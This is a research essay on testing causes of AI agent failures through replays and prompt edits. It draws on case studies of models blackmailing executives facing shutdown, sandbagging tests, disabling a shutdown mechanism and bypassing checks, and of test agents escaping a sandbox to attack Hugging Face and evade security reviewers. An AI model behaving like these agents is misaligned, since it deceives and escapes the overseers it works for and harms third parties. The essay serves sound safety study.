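If the engineers keep the skipped check and redraw the reading of the message, the refund rate falls from 100% to 30%, an effect of 0.7. Redrawing the check while keeping the misreading also has an effect of 0.7. These effects add up to 1.4, but redrawing both steps lowers the rate from 100% to 9%, an effect of only 0.91. The single effects overlap because correcting either mistake alone prevents most of the refunds.

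Letting each replay run to the end, as Shah's method does, increases the overlap. Redrawing the reading of the message then also redraws the check, so the reading's effect is 0.91. The check's effect is still 0.7, which brings the sum to 1.61. Blaming only the last step with a clear effect doesn't help either, because that step is the check, and the misreading then gets none of the blame.

Shah's software has a second method for these cases, based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. The idea is to put the mistakes back into the run one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each one adds. If the misreading goes in first, it raises the refund rate from 9% to 30%. If it goes in after the skipped check, it raises the rate from 30% to 100%. Its share is the average of the two:

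½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455

The same calculation gives the skipped check the same share, and the two shares add up to exactly 0.91. Shah ran the software on a simulated process with these probabilities and a third step that had no influence. The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes and about zero for the third step, with a total of 0.909.

The number of possible orders grows extremely fast with the length of the run, so the software tries only a random sample of them. A harder problem is that the steps of a real run depend on one another. For example, the agent might read the message correctly in a replay and refuse the refund, but the method may still require the recorded next step, in which the agent sends the money. The agent then has to continue from a refusal followed by a payment, a sequence it would rarely produce on its own.

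Shapley values are also easy to misuse, because they divide responsibility for a past failure and don't predict what a repair will achieve. Readers may wrongly take a share of 0.455 out of 0.91 to mean that correcting one mistake would solve half the problem. In new conversations like this one, the refund rate is 9%, and a compulsory date check that always worked would bring it to zero even if the agent read messages no better. The shop should choose whichever fix is cheaper or more reliable.

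Some evidence suggests that failures with several possible remedies are common. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a model did badly because the user revealed the task bit by bit. In 237 of these, they replaced the model's earlier replies, one at a time, with the word "Acknowledged" and replayed the user's remaining messages. At least one replacement improved the result in 151 conversations, and in 100 of those, several different replacements did. Searching for a single faulty reply would therefore have been misguided in most of the conversations that could be improved this way.

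Part of that improvement came from running the conversation again. Li and colleagues also replayed 40 of the conversations without any edit. Compared with these replays, 57 of 219 edits improved the result, 35 made it worse and 127 made no difference. The effect of a single edit also varied between replays. When the researchers twice repeated the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations, only 43 edits gave the same kind of result all three times, even at a temperature of zero.

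### Testing a proposed repair

Redrawing a step shows whether the agent could have done better on its own. Other methods replace the step with something better and check whether the run would then succeed. They differ in what they change and in whether they run the agent afterwards.

| Method | What it changes | How it gets the outcome | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalFlow | One step, with a small correction | Reruns programs, predicts the outcome of other tasks | Runs logged as separate, linked steps |
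| DoVer | A plan or a message between agents | Resumes the run from a saved checkpoint | A harness that can save and restore checkpoints |
| AgenTracer | An action in a run used for training | Reruns to create training labels, then predicts from the record | A model trained for the purpose |

CausalFlow has a language model propose three small corrections for each step of a failed run, and marks the step as responsible if any of them leads to success. Bonagiri and colleagues report that it repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across four sets of tasks. However, it reran the corrected version only for the programming tasks, where it could execute the code. For arithmetic, web questions and medical research, a model predicted whether the correction would have worked. These predictions account for 354 of the 555 repairs, almost two thirds.

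On the programming tasks, CausalFlow repaired 41.2% of failures, while asking the model to criticise and rewrite its own answer repaired 80.3%. The rewritten answers changed much more of the original, which makes them less useful for finding the faulty step. CausalFlow did better than rewriting on the other three sets, with repair rates from 21.9% on hard web questions to 52.4% in arithmetic.

Another drawback of CausalFlow is that the agent has to write its work as separate steps and mark how they connect. On the arithmetic problems, this lowered its accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0% before any repairs. The repairs brought accuracy back to 88.1%, the same as for an agent that didn't use CausalFlow.

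CausalFlow also doesn't include an unchanged replay for comparison, a gap that Canale and Soulis found in all the earlier replay methods they discuss. This matters when only one of three attempts has to succeed. An agent that recovers without correction 27.7% of the time, as in Canale and Soulis's random restarts, would succeed at least once in three attempts 62% of the time. The problem doesn't arise when the rest of the run is a fixed program that always gives the same result, but most agents are less predictable.

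In *DoVer* (2025), a model first reads the record of a run and suggests where the failure began. DoVer then edits the plan or message at that point, resumes the run and checks whether the suggestion was right. It can therefore reject a plausible explanation, which a method based on reading alone can't do. The main drawback is the engineering required. Adding checkpoints to two existing agent frameworks took considerable work, and systems whose agents work at the same time or whose internal state is inaccessible would need more. Some of the measurements also rely on a language model's judgment of whether the agents made progress.

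*AgenTracer* (2025) uses reruns to produce training data for a model that names the responsible agent and step. It replaced actions in failed runs until it found the one responsible for the failure, and inserted faults into other runs. The trained model has 8 billion parameters and beat much larger models of its time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18.18% on Who&When. It doesn't rerun new incidents, so its answer is a prediction, like that of any model that only reads the log. *Who&When Pro* also objects that *AgenTracer* regenerates whole runs, so the steps before the change may differ from the original, but it doesn't report how often this happens.

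Canale and Soulis used replay to test how well 13 models could diagnose failed runs. They gave each model the records of 62 failures and asked it to choose one step in each and a replacement action. Replays with the changes chosen by Grok 4.7, the best model, had a success rate 51.3 points higher than unchanged replays. For the weakest model, the gain was 32.3 points. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for the 78 pairwise comparisons. There were five failures that no model could fix.

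In this test, Canale and Soulis delete any free text in the replacement step, such as the reason given for a refund. Otherwise a model could write a full explanation of what to do into the replacement and rescue the run from almost any point, so its success would not show where the run had gone wrong.

One of the 62 runs shows how much can depend on a single step. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and after 44 steps the only thing wrong was the email to the customer. Nine models chose to correct step 43, where the agent sent that email. Seven of their corrected emails led to success in all five replays, whereas repeating the original email led to success in one in five. Another model chose step 42 and changed a refund amount that had been correct, and all five of its replays failed.

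Three of the five unchanged replays from step 42 succeeded, probably because the agent wrote the email again and often got it right. Five replays are too few to be sure, but they suggest that the faulty email was partly bad luck. It would have been wrong to conclude in a post-mortem that the agent doesn't know what to put in the email, although the email was certainly the faulty step.

How often a model chose the most popular step was a poor predictor of how well it repaired runs. GPT-6 Astra chose that step more often than any other model, in 87% of the runs, but ranked eighth for repairs. A model's diagnosis could also change when it was asked again. GPT-6 Luna analysed the same 62 runs twice and chose the same step both times in only 74% of them. An engineer who gets a confident diagnosis would therefore do well to ask again before changing anything.

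Canale and Soulis also tested whether models could intervene while a run was in progress, before knowing how it would end. Three of the four models they compared did about as well as they had with finished runs. GPT-6.1 Sol did clearly worse, with an improvement of 30.6 points instead of 45.2. It tended to intervene too early by making the agent read another document, after which the agent could repeat its original mistake. For that model, at least, some of the skill in explaining failures depended on being told that the run had failed.

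### Why a causal claim needs an experiment

Surveys of the field already treat replay as the strongest evidence of what a step contributed to a result. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) ranks changing an event and rerunning the agent highest, followed by tracing which information the agent used. Indirect signs of progress, such as completed subtasks, rank lowest.

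Pakhomov and Nijkamp want to turn this ranking into a rule for what researchers may claim. They point out that the field already defines causes by experiment. The usual definition of the decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would change the outcome. But many studies have a model read the record and estimate what the correction would have done. One of them, AgentLocate, states that its judge "does not execute" the test in its own definition.

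Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who claims "the agent failed because of X in its history" should restore the moment in question and let the same agent continue with two versions of the history that differ only in X. They list four kinds of change, which the shop's engineers could apply to the note in the grinder run.

| Change to the history | In the grinder run | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
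| Correct an error | Replace the note with "no approval on record" | Whether the note led to the payment |
| Change the source | Present the same note as a colleague's | Whether the agent trusts its own words too much |
| Substitute neutral text of the same length | Replace the earlier conversation with small talk | Whether the length of the history was the problem |
| Insert an error | Add the note to a conversation that went well | Whether the note is enough to cause a refund |

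Earlier experiments show that an agent's past can have large effects on what it does next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe one in which models repeatedly played a game that rewards cooperation, with a record of 80 earlier rounds. One model cooperated 6.9% of the time, but 97.4% of the time when the researchers replaced nearly all of the record with invented rounds in which everyone had cooperated. In another experiment, ChainSWE, agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same software. They solved 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers restored correct code before each one, and 36.5% when the agents had to build on their own earlier work. Someone who read only the failed runs might have concluded that the later bugs were harder.

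Pakhomov and Nijkamp also demand a measured replay agreement rate, and their main criticism of existing tools is that none reports one. Shah comes closest, arguing that a replay tool should report how often a replayed action matches the original. Shah's software calculates that rate, but the paper doesn't give the figure. Another study repeated the recorded actions at 590 points and checked that the list of actions was the same each time, but not that they had led to the same state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have good reason to insist on the stricter check, because in their own 24-state test, identical snapshots went on to behave differently from the original.

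Canale and Soulis meet part of the demand by checking the recorded results byte for byte, which establishes that the simulated shop is in the right state at the moment of the intervention. Establishing that the agent also behaves as it would have in the original run would require comparing restored runs with live ones.

The case for the standard has weak points. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not applied it themselves. One of their two measurements, on ActBench, used only finished records, and the other involved no language model. To find out how rare executed tests are, they had two AI agents classify 41 papers on agent failures from summaries, not the full papers. One classifier counted 22 papers that changed an agent's history or surroundings partway through a run, and the other counted 13. Both found very few that restored a working state and continued from it, one paper by the first count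 and three by the second.

Running a separate experiment for every explanation of every failure could also be too expensive. The proposal allows a researcher to rely on a cheaper method, such as a model that reads records, after checking it against experimental results from a representative set of cases and reporting how often it was wrong. The shop could replay 100 of its failed conversations, compare the results with a reading model's answers, and use the model for the rest with a known error rate. It would have to repeat the comparison whenever it changed the agent, because a new agent may fail in ways that the earlier comparison didn't cover.

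## Varying the prompt: what the model was responding to

Replays from different steps can show that the grinder refund became almost certain once the agent wrote "refund already agreed", but not what led it to write the note. The agent may have read the customer's message as proof of an approval. It may refund anyone who asks, to avoid complaints. Or it may have missed the 30-day limit, which comes far down the policy page. The engineers can test these explanations by changing what the agent reads and counting the refunds again.

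Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda call this kind of investigation model forensics. Their paper *Model Incrimination* applies it to six simulated tasks in which models do something worrying. The researchers first read the model's reasoning to collect possible explanations. They work out what each explanation predicts, edit the prompt or the environment to test the predictions, and run the model again. The reasoning can't confirm an explanation on its own, because it can misstate why the model acted.

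For the grinder refund, the predictions might look like this.

| Explanation | Add the question mark | Move the 30-day limit to the top of the policy | Have the customer add "no problem if not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the message as proof of approval | Fewer refunds | Little change | Little change |
| The agent pays to avoid a complaint | Little change | Little change | Fewer refunds |
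| The agent misses the 30-day limit | Little change | Fewer refunds | Little change |

The phrase "No problem if not" in the last edit also makes the message read more like a request, so it could reduce refunds even if the agent doesn't care about complaints. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists such side effects among the common errors in these experiments. Another is an incomplete edit, such as when the engineers add the question mark but leave the agent's own note, "refund already agreed", in the conversation.

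Adding an instruction never to refund a late order without a recorded approval would probably reduce refunds in all three cases. Like the forced date check, it might be a good fix without revealing why the agent issued the refund.

### A model that avoided work

Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed an automatic check in 13% of runs instead of fixing the old errors that made the check fail. In its reasoning, the model often wrote that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. It also argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

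These remarks suggest that the model may have been avoiding effort, or may have sincerely thought that it should leave the errors alone. Avoiding effort would explain why the workarounds became steadily rarer as the researchers removed errors. If the model sincerely thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have recommended doing so when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did.

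Both results favour the first explanation. The fall in the rate would be weaker evidence on its own, because a shorter list of errors also takes up less of the model's context, which might make the instructions harder to overlook. The researchers call these their simplest experiments on this case.

They then asked whether the model knew that the user would disapprove. They call a bad action misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm. A model that knew might try to hide what it had done, so they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would check. A narrow option would miss the workaround, and a broad one would catch it. The model did not choose the narrow option more often after cheating than after doing the job properly.

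This is weak evidence of innocence. The model may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cut corners but not to cover it up. Bayes' rule shows how much such doubts matter:

new odds = old odds × P(no cover-up | it knew) / P(no cover-up | it didn't know)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model knew, and that a model that didn't know would never show signs of a cover-up. If a model that knew would show them 95% of the time, their absence lowers the probability that it knew to 5%. If it would show them 60% of the time, the probability falls only to 29%. The evidence is also limited because 200 runs at a rate of 13% contain only about 26 workarounds. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real. They also concluded that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but that they could easily be wrong about this.

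An operator who only wants to stop the workarounds doesn't need to know the model's motive, because clearing the old errors before assigning the task would reduce the workarounds regardless. The motive matters more for predicting what the model will do in other tasks, where there may be no errors to clear.

### One instruction and a fall from 86% to 18%

Blackmail is the best-known example of worrying behaviour in tests. In Anthropic's original experiment, a model faced a planned shutdown and had information about an indiscretion by the executive responsible. Anthropic ruled out the obvious alternatives by telling the model that other decision makers were unavailable and would not change their minds. Claude Opus 4 sent a threat in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, according to *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed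 executives*.

Hopman and colleagues tested how much such behaviour depends on one instruction in the prompt. The instruction told the model to analyse its situation and what this meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 used blackmail in 86% of runs with the instruction and 18% without it.

Epidemiologists have a standard way to express such a result. If p₁ is the rate with the suspected cause and p₀ the rate without it, the attributable fraction is

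(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.86 − 0.18) / 0.86 ≈ 79%

So about 79% of the blackmail in runs with the instruction was in excess of what would have happened without it.

It is tempting to read this as the probability that the instruction caused the blackmail in any one run. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out when that reading is correct. He distinguishes two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity concerns runs that had the instruction and ended in blackmail. It is the chance that such a run would have ended without blackmail if the instruction had been missing.
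- The probability of sufficiency concerns runs that had no instruction and no blackmail. It is the chance that adding the instruction would have produced blackmail.

Under two assumptions, the probability of necessity equals the attributable fraction, and the probability of sufficiency is

(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) = 0.68 / 0.82 ≈ 83%

One assumption is that the runs with and without the instruction don't differ in any other way that affects blackmail. This is often doubtful in records of real events, because operators who use a risky instruction may also give their agents riskier jobs. In a replay, the investigator decides which runs get the instruction, so the assumption holds as long as the edit changes only the instruction.

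The other assumption, called monotonicity, is that the instruction never prevents blackmail that would otherwise have happened. Replays can't confirm this, as the question mark example showed. At the other extreme, the instruction prevented blackmail in every run that ended well, or 14 out of every 100. Those 14 runs would then account for 14 of the 18 threats sent without the instruction, so only 4 of the 86 threats sent with it would have been sent anyway. Without the assumption, necessity could therefore be anywhere from 79% to 95% and, by similar reasoning, sufficiency could be anywhere from 83% to 100%.

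Whether the instruction was necessary matters most to someone asking if it was to blame for a particular threat, while an operator thinking of adding it to an agent that has behaved well so far will care more about whether it is sufficient.

The two can differ greatly. Climate scientists apply the same formula to extreme weather by comparing simulations of the climate with and without human greenhouse gas emissions, and they call the result the "fraction of attributable risk". Suppose a heatwave has a 1% chance of happening each year with the emissions and a 0.1% chance without them. The attributable fraction is 90%, so the heatwave would probably not have happened without the emissions. But the probability of sufficiency is only 0.9%, because even with the emissions most years have no such heatwave.

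Attributable fractions also can't be read as shares of the blame, because the fractions for different factors can add up to more than 100%. Even if the instruction accounts for 79% of the blackmail, the model could account for more than 21%. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tested ten recent models on blackmail-like misconduct, found rates near zero when the model faced no threat or had no opportunity to misbehave. It also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1% of cases on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever did under any condition. Removing the threat, removing the opportunity or replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6 would each prevent nearly all the misconduct, so each of the three factors would have an attributable fraction close to 100%. An investigator who tested only one of them could report it as the cause.

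The blackmail figures are also out of date. *From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models in scenarios of blackmail, espionage and murder, with instructions that ranged from emphasising safety to permitting almost anything. It found that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have largely dealt with the problem in models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The 79% figure therefore describes one older model in one scenario, and an operator with a newer model would have to measure both rates again.

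### Causes that hide behind other causes

In an earlier set of case studies, Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz investigated why a model sometimes acts as a whistleblower. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email in which a company based in Myanmar sought money from investors. The company's documents included a legal review revealing that its main client used the product for mass surveillance. The model added concerns about this to the email in 65% of runs, but in none when the researchers replaced the review with mundane content.

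The researchers then removed possible reasons for concern, individually and in combination. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate from 65% to 35%, an attributable fraction of 46%. Changes aimed at legal risk and at harm to investors each lowered it by about 10 points. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several reasons together. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but lowered the rate once they had removed several other reasons. Testing only one change at a time would have led them to conclude that the country was irrelevant.

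How often the model disclosed the surveillance also depended on who would receive the email. It did so in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. A model acting on ethical concern alone should be at least as willing to inform a regulator as a board. Singh and Kroiz infer that the recipient's financial stake in the company influenced the model.

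The model's own justifications were a poor guide to what it was responding to. It cited many motives at once, and ethical motives had the largest effect but weren't cited most often, so a post-mortem that ranked causes by how often the model mentioned them would have put them in the wrong order.

### Reading the log against running the experiment

These case studies take researchers a lot of time. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) introduced CHIVE, a system that carries out simpler investigations automatically. It collects 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations. Another model flags surprising behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. An investigating agent then makes 5 to 15 edits to that prompt, collects 30 new responses to each version and counts how often the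 behaviour recurs. A judge model checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation. An investigation costs about $1.90, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, it returns a whole number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, the model gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9. To test whether the names caused the error, CHIVE's agent changed them.

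| Names in the function | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| max and min | 87% |
| upper and lower | 57% |
| a and min | 17% |
| max and offset | 7% |
| a and b | 3% |

The error mostly requires both names. The attributable fraction is 80% for replacing "max" alone and 92% for replacing "min" alone. These add up to 172% because either change is enough to break the combination. Adding a comment that explained what the two numbers really did only lowered the error rate to 73%, though a programmer might expect it to solve the problem.

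Other cases are closer to the mistakes that agents make. One model invented a file name for a tool call because its instructions required it to reply with "NO other text", which left it no way to report that the file was missing. Another looked up a streaming channel that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour.

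CHIVE's experiments also directly test how well someone can identify causes by reading a log. Karvonen and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They had already measured the effect of each edit by running it. To keep the correct answers clear, they used only edits that had shifted the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15.

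On 1,294 such questions about Gemma-3-27B, the reader was right for 73% of the edits that mattered and 74% of those that didn't, or about 73% overall. Guessing would give about 50%. When one edit that mattered was randomly paired with one that didn't, the reader gave the edit that mattered a higher probability 81% of the time.

The researchers then gave the reader tools for examining the activations inside Gemma-3-27B, the numbers it computes as it processes text. One tool answers questions about the activations, another describes them in words, and a third breaks them down into labelled features. None improved on reading the transcript alone, and the 81% figure stayed between 80.8% and 81.2%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the reader, the tool that describes activations in words lowered the figure from 79% to 65%.

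The tools usually picked up both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but not the connection between them. The researchers found an explicit statement of cause in the verbal descriptions for only three of the 479 edits that had an effect.

This matters for incident investigations, where developers also look inside their models. A finding such as "the model viewed the bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would not have used the bypass had it viewed it as illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues argue that such causal claims should be treated as suggestive until someone tests them by experiment. They still expect tools for looking inside models to help in harder cases. In a comment under *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of them gives the example of a model that may have behaved well only because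 it suspected a test without saying so. Testing this by experiment would require a scenario realistic enough to remove the suspicion, which can be very hard to build.

An accuracy of 73% is more encouraging for written post-mortems than the attribution scores in the previous section, but the task was also easier. The reader only had to judge a proposed cause, and the researchers had removed edits with middling effects and behaviours with no clear mechanism. Most of the prompts called for a single reply, not a long series of actions. The task was harder in one respect, because the edits that made no difference were plausible ones that the investigating agent had thought worth testing. If the shop's engineers predicted the effects of several edits with the same accuracy, they would still misjudge about one in four, but they could check each edit with 30 replays.

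Testing hypotheses may be more of a bottleneck than finding them. Karvonen and colleagues took four cases in which interpretability tools had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In each case, the cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. CHIVE also worked on models that wrote no reasoning before they answered. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, consider readable reasoning critical for finding the right questions. Both may be right, since most of CHIVE's cases are simple mistakes, while model forensics deals with more complicated conduct.

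Written reasoning can also leave out the cause of a model's choice. One model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. In its reasoning, it justified choosing *Phineas and Ferb* by the show's popularity. It chose the show in all 30 responses when the show was first in the list, but in only 4 of 30 when CHIVE's agent moved it to the end.

### The same action for different reasons

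Knowing everything that raises or lowers the rate of a behavior may still leave the model's motive unclear. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes two runs that illustrate this. In one, the model has a secret task of sending $500 to an address one letter different from that of the user's friend. In the other, the model repays the friend, but the researchers then edit its context so that the wrong address appears everywhere. Both records show the same payment to the same wrong address, and the models differ only in what they would do if the situation changed. If the correct address were restored, the second model should pay the friend, while the first should keep looking for a way to pay the other account.

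Changing the prompt can overturn the obvious explanation of a model's behaviour, as a case involving shutdown shows. Models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions not to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were unsure whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first, although the behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers stated that the shutdown instruction had priority, the models stopped disabling the mechanism.

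The attributable fraction of the ambiguity is therefore 100%. That is strong evidence against a drive for self-preservation that overrides clear orders. It doesn't exclude a weaker preference for continuing to run that affects the models' behaviour only when their orders conflict. To test for that, investigators could keep the conflict but replace the shutdown with something harmless, such as a change to the screen's colours. If the models ignored that instruction just as often, the shutdown itself would not have affected their behaviour.

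The essay lists ten cases in which worrying behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. For example, Gemini 3 Pro broke a rule to use only one tool after that tool became corrupted, and stopped doing so once its instructions covered that situation. The list doesn't show that most worrying behaviour is innocent, because the cases were chosen to illustrate this possibility.

It is also uncertain whether a model has motives in the way a person does. One part of its computation may drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. The essay avoids this problem by treating a motive as a simple factor that helps to explain behaviour in many situations. Calling Kimi K2 Thinking "lazy" then means that the amount of work a task involves predicts whether the model takes shortcuts. Investigators can test for such a motive with replays, but only by changing the situation in several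 ways.

### Can an edit excuse a model?

If changing a few sentences of a prompt makes a model behave, that doesn't necessarily mean the original prompt was at fault. Researchers have argued about this in a case of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. In the scenario, a model takes an arithmetic test and finds a document stating that if a model scores above 50%, the developers won't deploy it and will remove its knowledge of arithmetic. Some models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, then gave wrong answers on purpose.

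They may have done so to be deployed. But the investigators found that DeepSeek R1 often read the document as an instruction to do badly, in which case it was trying to comply. To separate the two explanations, the investigators designed two edits to make the user's wishes clearer without telling the model to do its best.

o3 stopped sandbagging with either of two edits to the prompt. One removed a sentence about wanting to see whether the model could be deployed, added neutral details to the document and marked the section on consequences as meant only for developers. The other replaced that section with a change log. According to the log, someone had removed the policy from the document because models shouldn't see it during tests. The model could still read the policy in the log, along with a note that it remained in force, so a model that wanted to be deployed had as much reason to fail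 as before.

A researcher on an earlier study of o3's sandbagging objected that this proved very little. Some combination of edits can probably remove almost any misbehaviour, even in a model trained to sandbag. Models are also good at reasoning their way to the conclusion that the user wants what they were going to do anyway. If developers blame confusion whenever an edit removes the misbehaviour, they will be able to explain away every warning sign.

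The investigators replied that they had not searched for an edit that worked. They had chosen each edit because the two explanations predicted different results, and had ruled out any that simply told the model not to sandbag. They had developed the edits on DeepSeek R1 and tried them on o3 only once.

Choosing edits in advance does protect against circular analysis, which is using the same data to pick a hypothesis and to confirm it. Suppose the shop's engineers try 20 edits that have no effect, with 30 replays each, and the true refund rate is always 40%. On average, the edit with the fewest refunds will show about 7 in 30, or 23%, and will seem to prevent two fifths of the refunds. The simplest remedy for the shop is to rerun that edit with fresh replays. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, took explicit measures against circular analysis when they tested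 how 12 features of a situation affect unsanctioned behaviour by language models.

But fresh replays don't answer the critic's main objection, which concerns edits that do work. Another set of experiments advanced the argument. The investigators had suspected that the sentence about deployment was confusing o3, and asked what would happen without it. The critic had results from 200 runs of each version. With a minimal prompt that left the sentence out, o3 still showed an accuracy gap of 10.6% when a high score would prevent its deployment and make it lose its knowledge of arithmetic. When a high score only meant that someone would update a spreadsheet, or that the model would lose points, o3 showed no significant gap.

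Confusion alone doesn't easily explain these results, because a confused model should also have misread the documents about spreadsheets and points. The investigators accepted that the data answered this objection. They also acknowledged that they had not studied o3 rigorously and that one of their concluding sentences was too strong. They still regarded the results of their two edits as evidence that the original scenario doesn't strongly establish a desire for deployment.

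Both sets of results can be true. The model may sandbag to protect its deployment only while the user's wishes are unclear enough to allow it. An edit that clarifies those wishes would then stop the behaviour but wouldn't show that the motive was absent. The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale if adding the question mark stops the refunds. The agent may have misread the message, or it may be inclined to pay whenever it can find a justification, and it could find another in the next customer's message. To tell these explanations apart, the engineers could keep the customer's message unclear but make the misreading harm the customer, for instance with "cancellation of my warranty agreed pls confirm". An agent that just misreads such messages should confirm the cancellation about as readily as it paid the refund.

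## Varying the oversight: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The shop's engineers can also leave the customer's message unchanged and change the oversight setting, for example by requiring an employee's approval above $100. OpenAI tried this kind of change after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw, which it has to use to retrieve a secret text, or flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some had impossible tasks and started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found one another through a shared software service and used it as a message board. Some got onto the internet and found working login details for Hugging Face. Between July 11 and 13, about 700 agents took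 part in an attack on the company's servers.

At OpenAI's request, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face to help them fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flag.

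OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives three kinds of evidence about why this happened: tests of different safeguards, patterns in the incident records, and the models' training history.

### The test with production safeguards

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. The company found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model has the harness and system instructions that OpenAI's customers get. The agents in July had simpler, generic instructions. The instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

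This comes close to a replay with an intervention, because it compares the same kind of task under two oversight settings. A fall of that size would make the July setting a structural cause, with an attributable fraction of at least 99%. But OpenAI leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the result, including the two rates, the number of runs and the name of the model. It mentions the ChatGPT harness in one place, and in another it mentions the Codex harness and calls the experiments preliminary. It probably tested a different model from the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because it had locked away that model's weights by July 23.

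Establishing a 100-fold fall would take many runs. If the model compromised infrastructure in 20% of runs with the July setting, a 100-fold fall would bring the rate to 0.2%. By the rule of three, OpenAI would need about 1,500 runs without a compromise to rule out a higher rate. Starting from 2%, it would need about 15,000. A few hundred runs could show that the safeguards greatly reduce the rate, but not that they reduce it 100-fold.

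The evaluation also changed both the harness and the instructions, so the model may have behaved better because the instructions told it to or because the new harness gave it fewer ways to misbehave. OpenAI could find out by testing the old and new harnesses with both the old and new instructions. If the instructions account for most of the improvement, adding them to future tests would take almost no effort. However, a model that behaves well only when told to may misbehave wherever someone leaves the instructions out. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique of the technical report, raises the concern that OpenAI confuses treating the symptoms of misalignment with reducing it.

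OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the most that its models could do. Its production filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, so leaving the filters on would have prevented the incident mainly by preventing the test. The people who run such tests need to know which safeguards reduce break-ins without reducing the number of tasks the model solves. An evaluation for them would have to report both break-ins and tasks solved.

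### A reviewer that could not intervene

OpenAI also tested auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model checks any action that needs special permission before the agent carries it out. This reviewer can block the action or ask the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran it over the records of some of the agents in the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

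So the reviewer can recognise such actions, at least in these records. The records don't establish how much harm the reviewer would have prevented, because the agents in them never encountered it. Once the reviewer blocks an action, we can no longer use the rest of the record to predict what the agent would do. The agent might give up, look for another way to reach the same goal, or make its next attempt look harmless.

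In the incident itself, the agents reacted to obstacles in several ways. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about how to get round automated security checks, usually when a check blocked their next step. But when one agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another objected and the first dropped the idea. After Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the remaining agents decided to wait.

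An agent that keeps trying can get past even a good reviewer. If the reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions, the chance that at least one gets through is 10% for one attempt but 88% for 20 independent ones. The 88% would be lower if the reviewer ended the run after a few blocks, and higher if the agent learned from each block. An agent that found a gap could also use a message board to tell hundreds of others.

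To measure the effect of auto-review, OpenAI would have to restore agents to the moment before the first flagged action, let the reviewer block that action, and allow the agents to continue. It would have to repeat this many times, alongside replays without the reviewer. OpenAI should also run the reviewer on ordinary work to measure the rate of false alarms, which it does not report.

OpenAI similarly says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitoring better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so the system may do worse on a new kind. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after receiving one in June.

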